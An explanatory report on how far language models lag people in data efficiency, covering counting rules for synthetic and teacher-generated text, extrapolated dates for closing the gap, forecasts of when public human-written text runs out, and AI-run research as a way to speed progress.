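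The grids contain no facts about the world, so adding their tokens to a model's human text makes little sense. Training on them is more like giving the model a better starting point, which evolution may also have given people. The benefit should be counted in r, the yearly gain from better methods.

### Four ways to count

A hypothetical student model starts with 200 million tokens of human text. A teacher model trained on 15 trillion tokens rewrites this text many times, producing another 5 billion tokens, and the student makes ten passes over both the original and the rewritten text. The student then makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100,000 problems taken from the human text, using 1,000 tokens per attempt, and a checker marks every attempt right or wrong.

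The table gives the model's data budget under four counting rules, and compares it with the 200 million tokens that a person takes in.

| Rule | What it includes | Data budget, in tokens | Multiple of a person's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | Each human-written token the model trained on, once | 200 million | 1 |
| Outside information | Human text, whatever the teacher's text adds, and the checker's verdicts | 225 million to 5.2 billion | 1.1 to 26 |
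| All processing | Every token of text, each time the model processes it | 152 billion | 760 |
| Teacher's data included | Human text and everything the teacher trained on | 15 trillion | 75,000 |

The range for outside information is wide because nobody knows how much the rewrites add to the originals. The low figure applies if the rewrites add nothing, and the high figure if every token counts as new. The verdicts contribute at most 100 million bits, or 25 million tokens.

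The choice of counting rule can matter more than any disagreement about the pace of progress. If the data requirement halved every year, for example, closing the gap would take 16 years counting the teacher's data, but the gap would already be closed counting only human text.

Both rules can give absurd results. A student model trained entirely on a teacher model's output would have a data budget of zero under the human-text rule. If we include the teacher's training data, a student trained on a single sentence from the teacher has a budget of 15 trillion tokens.

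When we estimate how much language a pupil has taken in, we include what the physics teacher said in class, but not everything the teacher has ever read. The outside-information rule treats machines the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because a pupil doesn't get a probability for every word the teacher might have said next. But the rule is fairer than ignoring the machine's teacher or counting everything that teacher was trained on.

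### Replay, imagination and rehearsal

People also produce their own practice material. They replay conversations, imagine what might happen next and rehearse what they are going to say, and no estimate of a person's 200 million tokens includes any of this.

BabyLM is a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text. One of the winning approaches in 2023 recombined sentences from the training text to make extra examples. The Transmitter compares this to people talking to themselves, and notes that the rules allowed it even though it "feels a bit like cheating". A similar attempt in 2024 was less successful. In 2025, the organizers limited the number of passes over the training text and added a track in which a model can learn from a teacher that adapts its material to the student. Counting only the student's human text in that track would miss whatever the teacher contributed.

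Byrnes thinks it is misleading to ignore internal practice when comparing people with machines. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. He would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest internally. But he would still consider the 40 million games very important for understanding how it learns.

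At one imagined game a minute, day and night, a person would need 76 years to play 40 million games, which supports Byrnes. Someone replying to him wondered whether people run such simulations unconsciously, much faster than real life. Byrnes didn't find this plausible, but he didn't explain why.

Knoche thinks imagined practice partly explains human data efficiency, and that language models could use it more. He cites Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside its own simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without first practising in the real game, and it did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times more data.

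Dreamer 4 saved data, and a lab with few recordings and plenty of computing power would be right to count only the recordings. Byrnes accepts this for practical purposes. He objects when someone concludes that the machine learns as a person does. A machine that needs as much data as a person but many lifetimes of practice has matched human data efficiency in only one sense.

### Matching the rule to the question

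To know whether human text will run out, we need to know how much of it must exist. A lab that wants a model for a language with little written material may already have a good teacher trained on other languages. It needs to count only the human text in the new language, because training the teacher didn't use up the teacher's corpus. A lab building the world's most capable model has no stronger teacher to rely on. If it uses synthetic text, it should also count the data used to train the model that wrote it, without double-counting text used to train both models.

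All processing is the best of the four rules for estimating compute, but it isn't enough by itself, because larger models use more compute per token and generating the synthetic text also takes compute. The teacher's own training may count too. Busbridge and colleagues leave it out when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but include it when a lab trains a teacher just to produce one student.

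The best rule for judging how closely a machine's learning resembles a person's is to count outside information and report the amount of processing alongside it. We can't calculate a full ratio of machine to human processing, because nobody has measured how much people replay and imagine experiences. But a rough upper limit for people can be enough to reveal a large difference, as it is for AlphaZero's 40 million games.

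A projection also has to use the same counting rule for the gap and the yearly gain. The usual estimate of the gap, a factor of about 100,000, compares a person's language with the whole corpus that a model trained on. A method that relies on a teacher trained on a corpus of that size hasn't closed any of this gap, even if its student trains on very little text. The multipliers of 1.48 to 1.80 from Kim and colleagues therefore shouldn't go straight into the yearly gain unless someone gets similar results with a generator trained on the same 200 million tokens. The factor of 3 to 3.5 implied by the results of Yang and colleagues is easier to justify including, though it comes from experiments with at least 10 billion tokens of human text, 50 times what a person takes in. The estimate of 1.2 a year for learning alone needs no such correction, because the experiments behind it didn't use text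 from a teacher.

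## What dates do the extrapolations give?

If progress continues at the published rates, machines would match human data efficiency sometime between the late 2030s and the 2130s. The range is wide because the date depends mostly on the yearly rate of improvement, which nobody has measured well. Steady progress is also a large assumption, since improvement may level off or somebody may find a much better method.

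### Steady progress

The time to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly multiplier. For a gap of 100,000 and a multiplier of 3, that is 11.5/1.1, or about 10 years.

The table uses three published rates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experiment on Patel's website, gives 1.57 a year for better text and better model recipes together, and 1.24 for recipes alone. It also quotes an estimate of 3 from Ho and colleagues. All three are compute multipliers, so the first three rows apply only if the whole saving comes from using fewer tokens. If the saving is split evenly between tokens and parameters, the data multiplier is the square root of the compute multiplier, and matching human data efficiency takes twice as long at each rate.

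| Yearly compute multiplier | Share of the saving that goes to tokens | Years to close a gap of 10 | Gap of 100,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 1.57 | All | 5 | 26 | 31 |
| 1.24 | All | 11 | 54 | 64 |
| 3 | Half | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| 1.57 | Half | 10 | 51 | 61 |
| 1.24 | Half | 21 | 107 | 128 |

The usual estimate of the gap for language as a whole is 100,000-fold, and the highest published estimate is a million-fold. The grammar tests suggest a gap closer to 10-fold. Counting from the end of 2026, the 100,000-fold gap closes in about 2037, 2052 or 2080 if all the savings come from tokens, and in about 2048, 2078 or 2134 if half of them do.

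The direct evidence on tokens suggests a data multiplier of about 1.5 a year if better text is included, so machine learning would match human data efficiency in 28 years. The estimate for learning alone is 1.2 a year, which gives 63 years, or about 2090. This second estimate is the safer basis for a projection this long.

These dates assume a fixed target of matching today's models with the amount of text a person encounters. Training corpora grew about 80-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 4 Scout in 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. If the target were always the newest model and corpora kept growing at that rate, a yearly data multiplier of 1.57 would never catch up.

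Larger models would bring the date forward, but not by much. An infinitely large model needs about an eighth as much data as a compute-optimal one, which reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to 12,500. If data efficiency improves by a factor of 1.57 a year, this shortens the wait of 26 years by 4.6 years. The reduction is less than two years if the yearly factor is 3, and almost ten years if it is 1.24.

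The date depends most on the yearly rate. With a gap of 100,000 and a yearly data multiplier of 1.57, a tenfold error in the gap changes the date by 5 years. Raising the multiplier to 3 brings the date forward by 15 years, and lowering it to 1.24 delays it by 28. Assigning half of the saving to tokens instead of all of it changes the date by 26 years.

Small errors in the data multiplier matter most when progress is slow. Lowering it from 3.0 to 2.9 adds four months, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 adds 58 years. The evidence is much less precise than these differences. The estimate of 3 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, so closing the gap could take anywhere from 28 years to less than 3, even if the whole saving is in tokens. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel isn't sure that training has become much more data-efficient in the last few years. If the true multiplier were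 1.05, closing the gap would take 236 years.

### If progress levels off

If better methods can reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of 100, they can shrink a gap of 100,000 only to 1,000. Using an infinitely large model as well would reduce it to 125.

Epoch AI used a convenient formula for this kind of ceiling in a 2023 model that forecasts when AI will transform the economy. If steady progress would have produced a gain of g, and the limit is K, the actual gain is

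K × (1 − e^(−g/K))

While g is much smaller than K, this is almost the same as g. As g grows past K, the gain flattens out just below the limit. The table compares steady growth of 1.57 a year with the same growth under a limit of 100.

| Years | Gain with steady growth | Gain with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 |
| 8 | 37 | 31 |
| 10 | 91 | 60 |
| 15 | 868 | 100 |
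| 26 | 124,000 | 100 |

One curve reaches human data efficiency in year 26 and the other never does, but after six years they differ by only 7%. In the experiment on Patel's website, the total gain over the six years from 2019 to 2025 was about 15, with a one-standard-deviation range of 11 to 20, so the result fits both curves.

Progress might also slow gradually. A curve that starts at nearly twofold a year and slows to 1.3-fold by year six would also reach a gain of 15, and could also level off at 100. In year three it would be ahead of steady growth, with a gain of 5.2 instead of 3.9, but the yearly results vary too much to show this difference.

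The main fit by Ho and colleagues assumes a steady rate of improvement, so it will return a steady rate whether or not a limit lies ahead. Fitting the same formula to a longer record would not change that.

Nobody has measured where the limit is. Epoch AI took its yearly rate from past progress in image recognition, but it took the ceiling from a poll of its own staff. The median answer allowed a further saving in computation of about 5.2 orders of magnitude after 2023, or a factor of about 160,000. If that saving is split evenly between tokens and computation per token, it cuts tokens only 400-fold, which is far too little to close a 100,000-fold gap. Closing the gap would take a 10-billion-fold saving in computation, and Epoch AI's distribution gives that about one chance in six.

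Early trends can be badly misleading. In Q Labs' Slowrun contest, the pace of the first three weeks projected a data multiplier of 100,000 by October 2026, but the June record was 12.9.

### If somebody finds a better method

A fitted trend can also give a date far too late, because it reflects only methods already found. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that somebody could invent a prototype of the missing method at any time, and that labs could then scale it up within a year. The precedent is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which became a central part of training for every frontier model during 2025.

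A single discovery could shorten these timelines by more than a decade. Core Automation is aiming for models that need 100 times less data. If it succeeded, the time needed to close a 100,000-fold gap would drop from 26 years to 15 if efficiency improves 1.57-fold a year, and from 54 years to 32 if it improves 1.24-fold a year.

Progress could plausibly come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in compute efficiency since 2012 to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and tokens. A trend line spreads such changes evenly over the years, but a forecaster in 2016 couldn't have predicted the transformer from one. We have no good way to estimate when the next jump will come, so the possibility widens the range of dates, but we can't say how far to move the central estimate.

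### Past extrapolations

*Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) estimated how much text a network would need to match people at grammar. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen trained 125 LSTMs, the design that preceded the transformer, in five sizes on 2 million to 80 million words of Wikipedia. They tested whether the networks favored the right verb in sentences such as "the author next to the guards has books". Beyond a fairly small size, making the networks larger stopped improving their results.

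For constructions where the networks did worse than people, the researchers measured how much the error fell when they doubled the text from 20 million to 40 million words. They then assumed that each further doubling would remove the same share of the remaining error. If that share is c, the error after k more doublings is

starting error × (1 − c)^k

and the network needs 40 million × 2^k words. By this method, every remaining construction would take more than 10 billion words, at least eight doublings away. Most would take trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy.

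The researchers chose that doubling because it gave a larger improvement than the others above 10 million words, which made the estimate conservative. But their appendix shows that the choice can change the estimate by 68 orders of magnitude, which makes the fit a poor forecast. For sentences such as "the authors know many different languages and have books", the requirement is about 10¹⁰ words based on the doubling from 20 to 40 million, 2 × 10¹⁶ based on the next doubling, and 4 × 10⁷⁸ based on the one before. For some other constructions, the error rose between 10 and 20 million words, so the method gave no answer.

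A year later, a different kind of network did well with far less text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. With 100 million words, RoBERTa scored within nine percentage points of people on BLiMP, the set of paired sentences that BabyLM also uses. Nearly all of the improvement in agreement between words came as the training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words.

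This doesn't strictly refute the 2019 estimate, which was about LSTMs. The tests also differed, and RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a verb, which probably makes agreement easier. But van Schijndel and colleagues also concluded that learning grammar from realistic amounts of text would probably require built-in grammatical structure or explicit teaching. They had some evidence for this, since two early transformers trained on far more text did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement tests. GPT-BERT later scored 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, without built-in grammatical structure or explicit teaching.

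Zhang and colleagues made their own projection by plotting scores against the logarithm of the number of training words and fitting an S-shaped curve to each ability. For basic features of grammar and meaning, such as parts of speech and who did what to whom, the curves reached 90% of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words. On most of five harder language-understanding tasks, the fastest improvement came after a billion words, and the curves showed little sign of flattening at 30 billion. The researchers expected further gains with 10 to 100 times more text (300 billion to 3 trillion words).

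The order in which abilities appear has held up well, since BabyLM models also learn grammar long before elementary facts. The amounts are less certain, partly because "attainable" here meant the best score of any model in the study, so a curve could flatten near that score while still well below human level. Zhang and colleagues also chose their S-shaped curve because it fitted well, and noted that an exponential curve might be reasonable too.

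They also pointed to a conflicting result from Raffel and colleagues, whose models did about as well on similar tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion. Raffel's team kept the total amount of text processed the same by repeating the smaller corpus. Some of the apparent need for billions of words may therefore have been a need for more training steps.

Estimates for vision were revised the most. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) extrapolated from a scaling experiment to estimate how much everyday visual experience a network would need to recognize objects in photographs as well as people do. The estimates were typically between a million and a billion years, and even the most optimistic assumptions gave orders of magnitude more than a lifetime.

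Two years later, Orhan's *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) gave an estimate of 2.3 years, by extrapolating to a larger model, more video and higher-resolution images together. The experiments used models with up to 633 million parameters and up to 5,000 hours of video. The projected model has 2.5 billion parameters and is trained on images twice as wide and twice as tall, from 20,000 hours of video, which is about how long a child has been awake by the age of five.

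The new estimate is at least 400,000 times lower than the old one. It also requires much less extrapolation, roughly fourfold in parameters, video and pixels, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it is still a projection, and it covers only one visual task. Neither estimate applies to learning language, though the difference between them shows that a data gap can depend heavily on what else researchers hold fixed.

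### Forecasts based on judgement

Nobody seems to have published a fitted forecast of the year language models will match human data efficiency. The explicit forecasts are based on judgement, and most depend on an event that would break the trend.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, gives the earliest date. In the scenario, AI systems begin 2027 about as data-efficient as they were in 2025 and surpass people by the end of the year. Closing a 100,000-fold gap in twelve months would mean halving the data requirement every 22 days. Progress is this fast in the scenario because AI systems take over the research. In October 2027, an AI agent is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain. The forecasters had wanted to compare data efficiency instead, but couldn't settle on a good definition.

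Forethought, a research group, made a similar forecast in 2026 but gave no calendar date. It expects AI to need no more data than people by the end of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI-run research makes many years of progress in one. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, and a lab could search for it in several ways at once: better training from scratch, better learning within a conversation, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

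Forethought is less sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved. Its forecast also uses a different target from the table of dates. It counts only the real-world data that an already trained AI needs to learn a job, not the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. AI could reach that target much sooner than it could learn language from 200 million tokens.

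Investors are betting on a longer period of ordinary research. Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, contrasts labs that focus on scaling, which work on a one-to-two-year horizon, with research projects that may take 5 to 10 years. Flapping Airplanes was set up for the longer projects. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised $1 billion in October and has no product yet.

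The company puts the gap at a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000, according to The Decoder. Closing it in 10 years would take a data multiplier of 3.2 to 4 a year, and closing it in 5 would take 10 to 16, both well above the trend. But Cahn doesn't promise that the gap will close within that horizon, which is how long the investors are prepared to wait, and says a lab of this kind should make many bets that each have a low chance of working.

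Pessimists tend to rely on the current trend. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* observes that nobody seems to think learning efficiency is improving fast enough to close the gap soon. This fairly describes the optimists too, since *AI 2027* and Forethought both expect the rate to rise sharply before the gap closes.

In another online debate, about how soon AI will transform the economy, one participant predicted that neural networks would never reach human data efficiency, because the scaling laws are so regular and because evolution gives people a head start that a network has to make up for with more data. Another participant replied that labs can use scaling laws to decide how to divide computation between parameters and data, but not to work out how little data would be enough for useful work. The reply seems right but incomplete, because the same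 laws also limit how much data a larger model can save.

Knoche has made a more specific forecast about driving. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its world, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The system might also need a few familiar techniques for getting more out of limited data, and it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current cars, so it wouldn't be a practical product. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, far more than a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the time a 16-year-old has spent awake.

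## Will human-written text run out first?

At recent growth rates, AI labs would use up the public stock of human-written text in about 2028, decades before better training methods would close a 100,000-fold gap in data efficiency between models and people. But labs could avoid a shortage without closing that gap if the value of each token rose about as fast as their demand for tokens, which has grown roughly 2.4-fold a year.

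### How much text there is

Most predictions of a shortage go back to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI. The study uses Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web and estimates that it holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives around 440 trillion tokens. The study's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

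As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much people write. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure by the number of users in other years, and added up the years. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, includes pages that search engines can't reach, so they treat it as an upper bound.

Much of the web is useless for training, and the estimate assumes that labs can use only 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. But labs can train on good text several times, which the estimate counts as multiplying the stock by 3 to 5. These adjustments roughly cancel, turning 510 trillion tokens into 150 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The published figure is 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That would be perhaps 60 to 100 trillion different tokens, each used three to five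 times.

### Two forecasts

To estimate when this stock will run out, Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand by extending the past growth of training sets. In a sample of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). The forecast starts from the largest datasets of 2024, which had around 10 trillion tokens.

They also made a second projection from computation. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and a compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter, so a training run with C operations uses

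D = √(20C/6)

tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 400 trillion, roughly the effective stock they expected by then. Giving the two projections equal weight, they got a median date of 2028 and an 80% chance that the stock runs out between 2026 and 2032.

An earlier forecast by mostly the same team turned out to be wrong. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality language data to run out before 2026, with both central estimates in 2024. They assumed that about half of all good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which limited the total to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training text than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that models can train on the same text several times raised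 it again. By April 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than three times the total estimated in 2022.

The new estimate of the stock of text is 30 times larger than the old one, but it moved the date by only about four years. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock 30 times larger lasts only 3.9 years longer. The 2024 forecast also depends on a judgement about which text is good enough, but the fast growth in demand limits the effect of an error there too. If labs can use 40% of the web instead of 10%, the text runs out about 19 months later.

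Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised the forecast since. Silicon Canals still relies on the 2024 figures, as does 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article about the shortage.

### Where things stand

Elon Musk has claimed that developers have exhausted all human data for AI training, and Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both and rejects this framing, noting that developers have built almost all of their models from the public web.

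Published corpora aren't evidence that the public web is exhausted either. The largest, which date from spring 2025, contain 36 to 40 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate of the stock. According to *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, the Chinese lab Z.ai raised its training text from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, its early 2026 model. That is about 1.5-fold growth a year, well below the older trend.

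Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. This figure seems to be inferred from the model's estimated training computation rather than counted from text, because dividing that computation by 6 operations for each of the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses per token gives nearly the same number. The figure could therefore include repeated passes over the same text and post-training.

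Demand can also be estimated from computation. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute-optimal run of that size would use 41 trillion tokens, close to the size of the largest published corpora. Computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so compute-optimal datasets, which grow with the square root of computation, would grow about 2.2-fold a year. A run big enough to use the whole stock would need 100 times Grok 4's computation, which is just under three years of growth. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so this again points to 2028.

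### The race

If the largest corpus has D tokens and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a stock of S tokens after

t = ln(S/D) / ln g

years. The table starts from 40 trillion tokens. The growth rates are the recent one for Z.ai, the trend from the 2024 study, and a later Epoch AI estimate for language datasets.

| Yearly growth in tokens used | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
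|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | 7.9 years |
| 2.4-fold | 1.0 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 3.7-fold | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

The middle figure of 2.3 years gives a date of August 2027 if we count from spring 2025, or early 2029 if the biggest labs still use about 40 trillion tokens today. We can't tell which date is more accurate because the leading companies don't publish how many tokens they use.

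Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take more than ten years even if data efficiency tripled every year. Human-written text therefore runs out before the gap closes under any plausible combination of these inputs, unless someone finds a much better method.

Avoiding a shortage of text is much easier than matching human data efficiency. Suppose that with today's methods, labs would need 2.4 times as much text each year as the year before to get the results they want. If better methods make each token r times as useful every year, the amount of text labs need grows by a factor of only 2.4/r a year.

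| Yearly data multiplier, r | Years until labs need 300 trillion tokens | Years to close a gap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 2.3 | never |
| 1.2 | 2.9 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 28 |
| 2 | 11 | 17 |
| 2.4 | never | 13 |
| 3 | never | 10 |

To get through the next five years, labs would need a gain of about 11-fold in total, or 1.6-fold a year. That is slightly more than the estimated 1.5-fold a year from better text and better learning together. But the estimate of 1.2 for better learning alone is safer here too, because the stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for filtering, and stricter filtering would shrink it. At 1.2-fold a year, better methods would postpone the shortage by only about seven months.

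Villalobos and colleagues are more hopeful. They say data efficiency might be improving fast enough to make up for the exhausted stock of text, citing Ho and colleagues' finding that the computation needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year. That rate would be barely enough if the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. If only half of the saving did, measured on a log scale, data efficiency would improve about 1.6-fold a year, which would be too slow.

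Another problem with comparing r to 2.4 is that corpora grew 2.4-fold a year while methods were also improving, so models benefited from both. If the supply of text stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow. Keeping up the old pace would take a data multiplier 2.4 times the old one, or 2.9 to 3.6 a year.

Slower growth in computation would make it easier for data efficiency to keep up with demand for data. Power supplies and chip production limit how long computation can keep growing fivefold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues expect growth to slow after about 2030. If computation only doubled each year, compute-optimal datasets would grow 1.4-fold a year, and a data multiplier of 1.5 would be enough.

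Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately, because a lab could keep its corpus at 300 trillion tokens and make its models larger. Using the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues find that this could eventually give the same improvement as using about 100 times more computation to scale models and data together. That is nearly three years of growth in computation at the recent rate, but the last part of that improvement would require enormous models.

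### What stretches the stock

Reusing text can't extend the forecast, because the 300 trillion tokens already include reuse. Using all private text would delay the shortage, but only by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. No lab could get all of this text, because rival companies control different parts. Its quality is also probably low, and training on people's private messages would seriously breach their privacy.

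Labs are also buying text. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were competing to secure high-quality sources and sometimes paying for them. In July 2026, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold in a few months. At about 120,000 tokens a book, a million books hold 120 billion tokens, only 0.3% of a 40-trillion-token corpus, so the companies presumably want the books for their quality.

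Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Images and video add less than their file sizes suggest. At about 30 tokens for each image or second of video, the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text makes the stock about four times as large, which again covers less than two years of growth. Labs do train on this material. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 trained on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. But a second of video may teach a language model much less than 30 tokens of text would.

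Generated text has no such limit on quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. How much a new model can learn from such text depends on where the information in it came from.

### What shrinks it

Overtraining uses up text faster. A lab that trains on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same computation. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all labs did this, the stock would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. With 100-fold overtraining, which is realistic only for small models, it would have run out in 2025.

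New human text is also getting harder to find. Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, that number had fallen below 50,000, according to 爱范儿. The most skilled and respected contributors were especially likely to leave. The old text remains, but future models will have less writing by programmers about newer software to learn from.

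The worldwide total also hides shortages in particular languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share also applies to tokens, the public web has about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which 0.7 to 2.6 trillion are good enough to use. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company behind the 2023 model Skywork-13B had already collected about 3 trillion. Either the 1.3% figure is too low or Chinese labs had run out of new, usable Chinese web text by 2023.

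Some skills have hardly ever been written down in public text, so the date when web text runs out makes little difference for them. Patel points to job advertisements seeking experts to produce training examples of such work, including turning old documents into polished Word files and writing realistic legal reviews of company mergers.

### How scarcity changes incentives

While text was plentiful, labs welcomed methods that reached the same result with fewer tokens and less computation, because processing each token costs money. But they had no use for methods that spent extra computation to learn more from each token, because fresh text was cheaper. Gu says in *More learning, less data* that researchers have long known about the gap in data efficiency between models and people but ignored it because scaling worked so well.

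Villalobos and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had probably missed many easy ways to use less data, because ordinary text had never been scarce. In their 2024 study, they add that leading labs spend far more on computation than on data, and they expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. They predict that the extra spending will produce a solution, though this is their judgement and not a result of their model.

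Past trends may therefore understate what labs could do if they tried. The fixed-text experiments suggest how much improvement is within easy reach. The best methods learn as much from a fixed amount of text as models that already reuse their text would learn from 3 to 4 times as much. If that held at full scale, it would offset about a year and a half of growth in demand for text. This gain would happen only once, and labs would need another soon afterwards.

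A shortage of human-written text may not push labs towards human-like learning at all. A lab that runs short can pay experts to write more or generate text with a model, and the companies that supply expert-written data already earn billions of dollars a year. Either approach would keep models improving without reducing the amount of data they need. A shortage makes a faster rise in data efficiency more likely, but most of the new money may not go to research on it.

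### If the gap stays open

A large gap in data efficiency between models and humans may do little commercial harm. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, because they could work on only one project at a time. A model's training cost can be spread over billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill cost $100 million, the cost per use would be 10 cents over a billion uses but $100,000 over a thousand.

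Patel thinks labs can train models for most common office tasks in this way, and takes the labs' revenue growth as evidence. He doubts it will work for jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and counts software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, thinks the pursuit of human data efficiency is a distraction. He compares it to working on your weaknesses instead of building on your strengths. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but copying it might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods are improving quickly. In his view, a model doesn't need to learn on the job as people do. If it can search a detailed record of someone's past work and hold enough of it in its prompt, the result will look much the same.

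That seems a good answer for a worker's preferences or a company's procedures, which fit in a prompt, but it is less convincing for a skill that takes months of practice. Lambert himself notes that no web-sized body of text exists for training models on long, complex tasks such as original biology research.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the labs' spending as evidence that a human-like learner is not close. The labs are paying a supply chain of companies to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. This would be a waste of money if a human-like learner were close, because it could pick up such skills at work. But a lab might reasonably pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expected a better learner in three years.

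Others argue that no amount of advance training will be enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call this the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they hold that the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, so a model's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the answer because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning from experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever, like Patel, sees the problem as a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic.

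The argument is strongest for tasks that are rare or change quickly. A lab can't spread its costs over billions of uses if only a few hundred people need the skill, or if the skill is out of date before experts finish writing examples. Sometimes more data can't be bought at all. Tucker and colleagues cite ancient languages, for which a limited number of text fragments survive, as well as medical tests and robotics, where each new piece of data is expensive. If machines continue to need more data than humans, that would limit AI much more in these areas than in routine office work.

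## Could AI-run research change the trend?

AI-run research could help machine learning match human data efficiency decades sooner. At the estimated gain of 1.2-fold a year from better learning alone, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 years. A one-off doubling of research speed would cut that to about 32 years. Closing the gap within ten years would require a much larger speed-up or a much better learning method. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up general progress at one leading lab, but little public evidence that it is speeding up gains in data efficiency.

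AI systems could break the trend even if they learn inefficiently themselves. A model that needed trillions of tokens to learn programming can still program, and a lab can run thousands of copies of it day and night. If those copies are good enough at research, they might invent a system that learns from much less data.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out this argument in detail. It predicts three stages. First, labs keep scaling until their AI systems match people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI-run research speeds up enormously while the number of chips hardly grows. Finally, AI systems learn thousands of jobs from real-world data.

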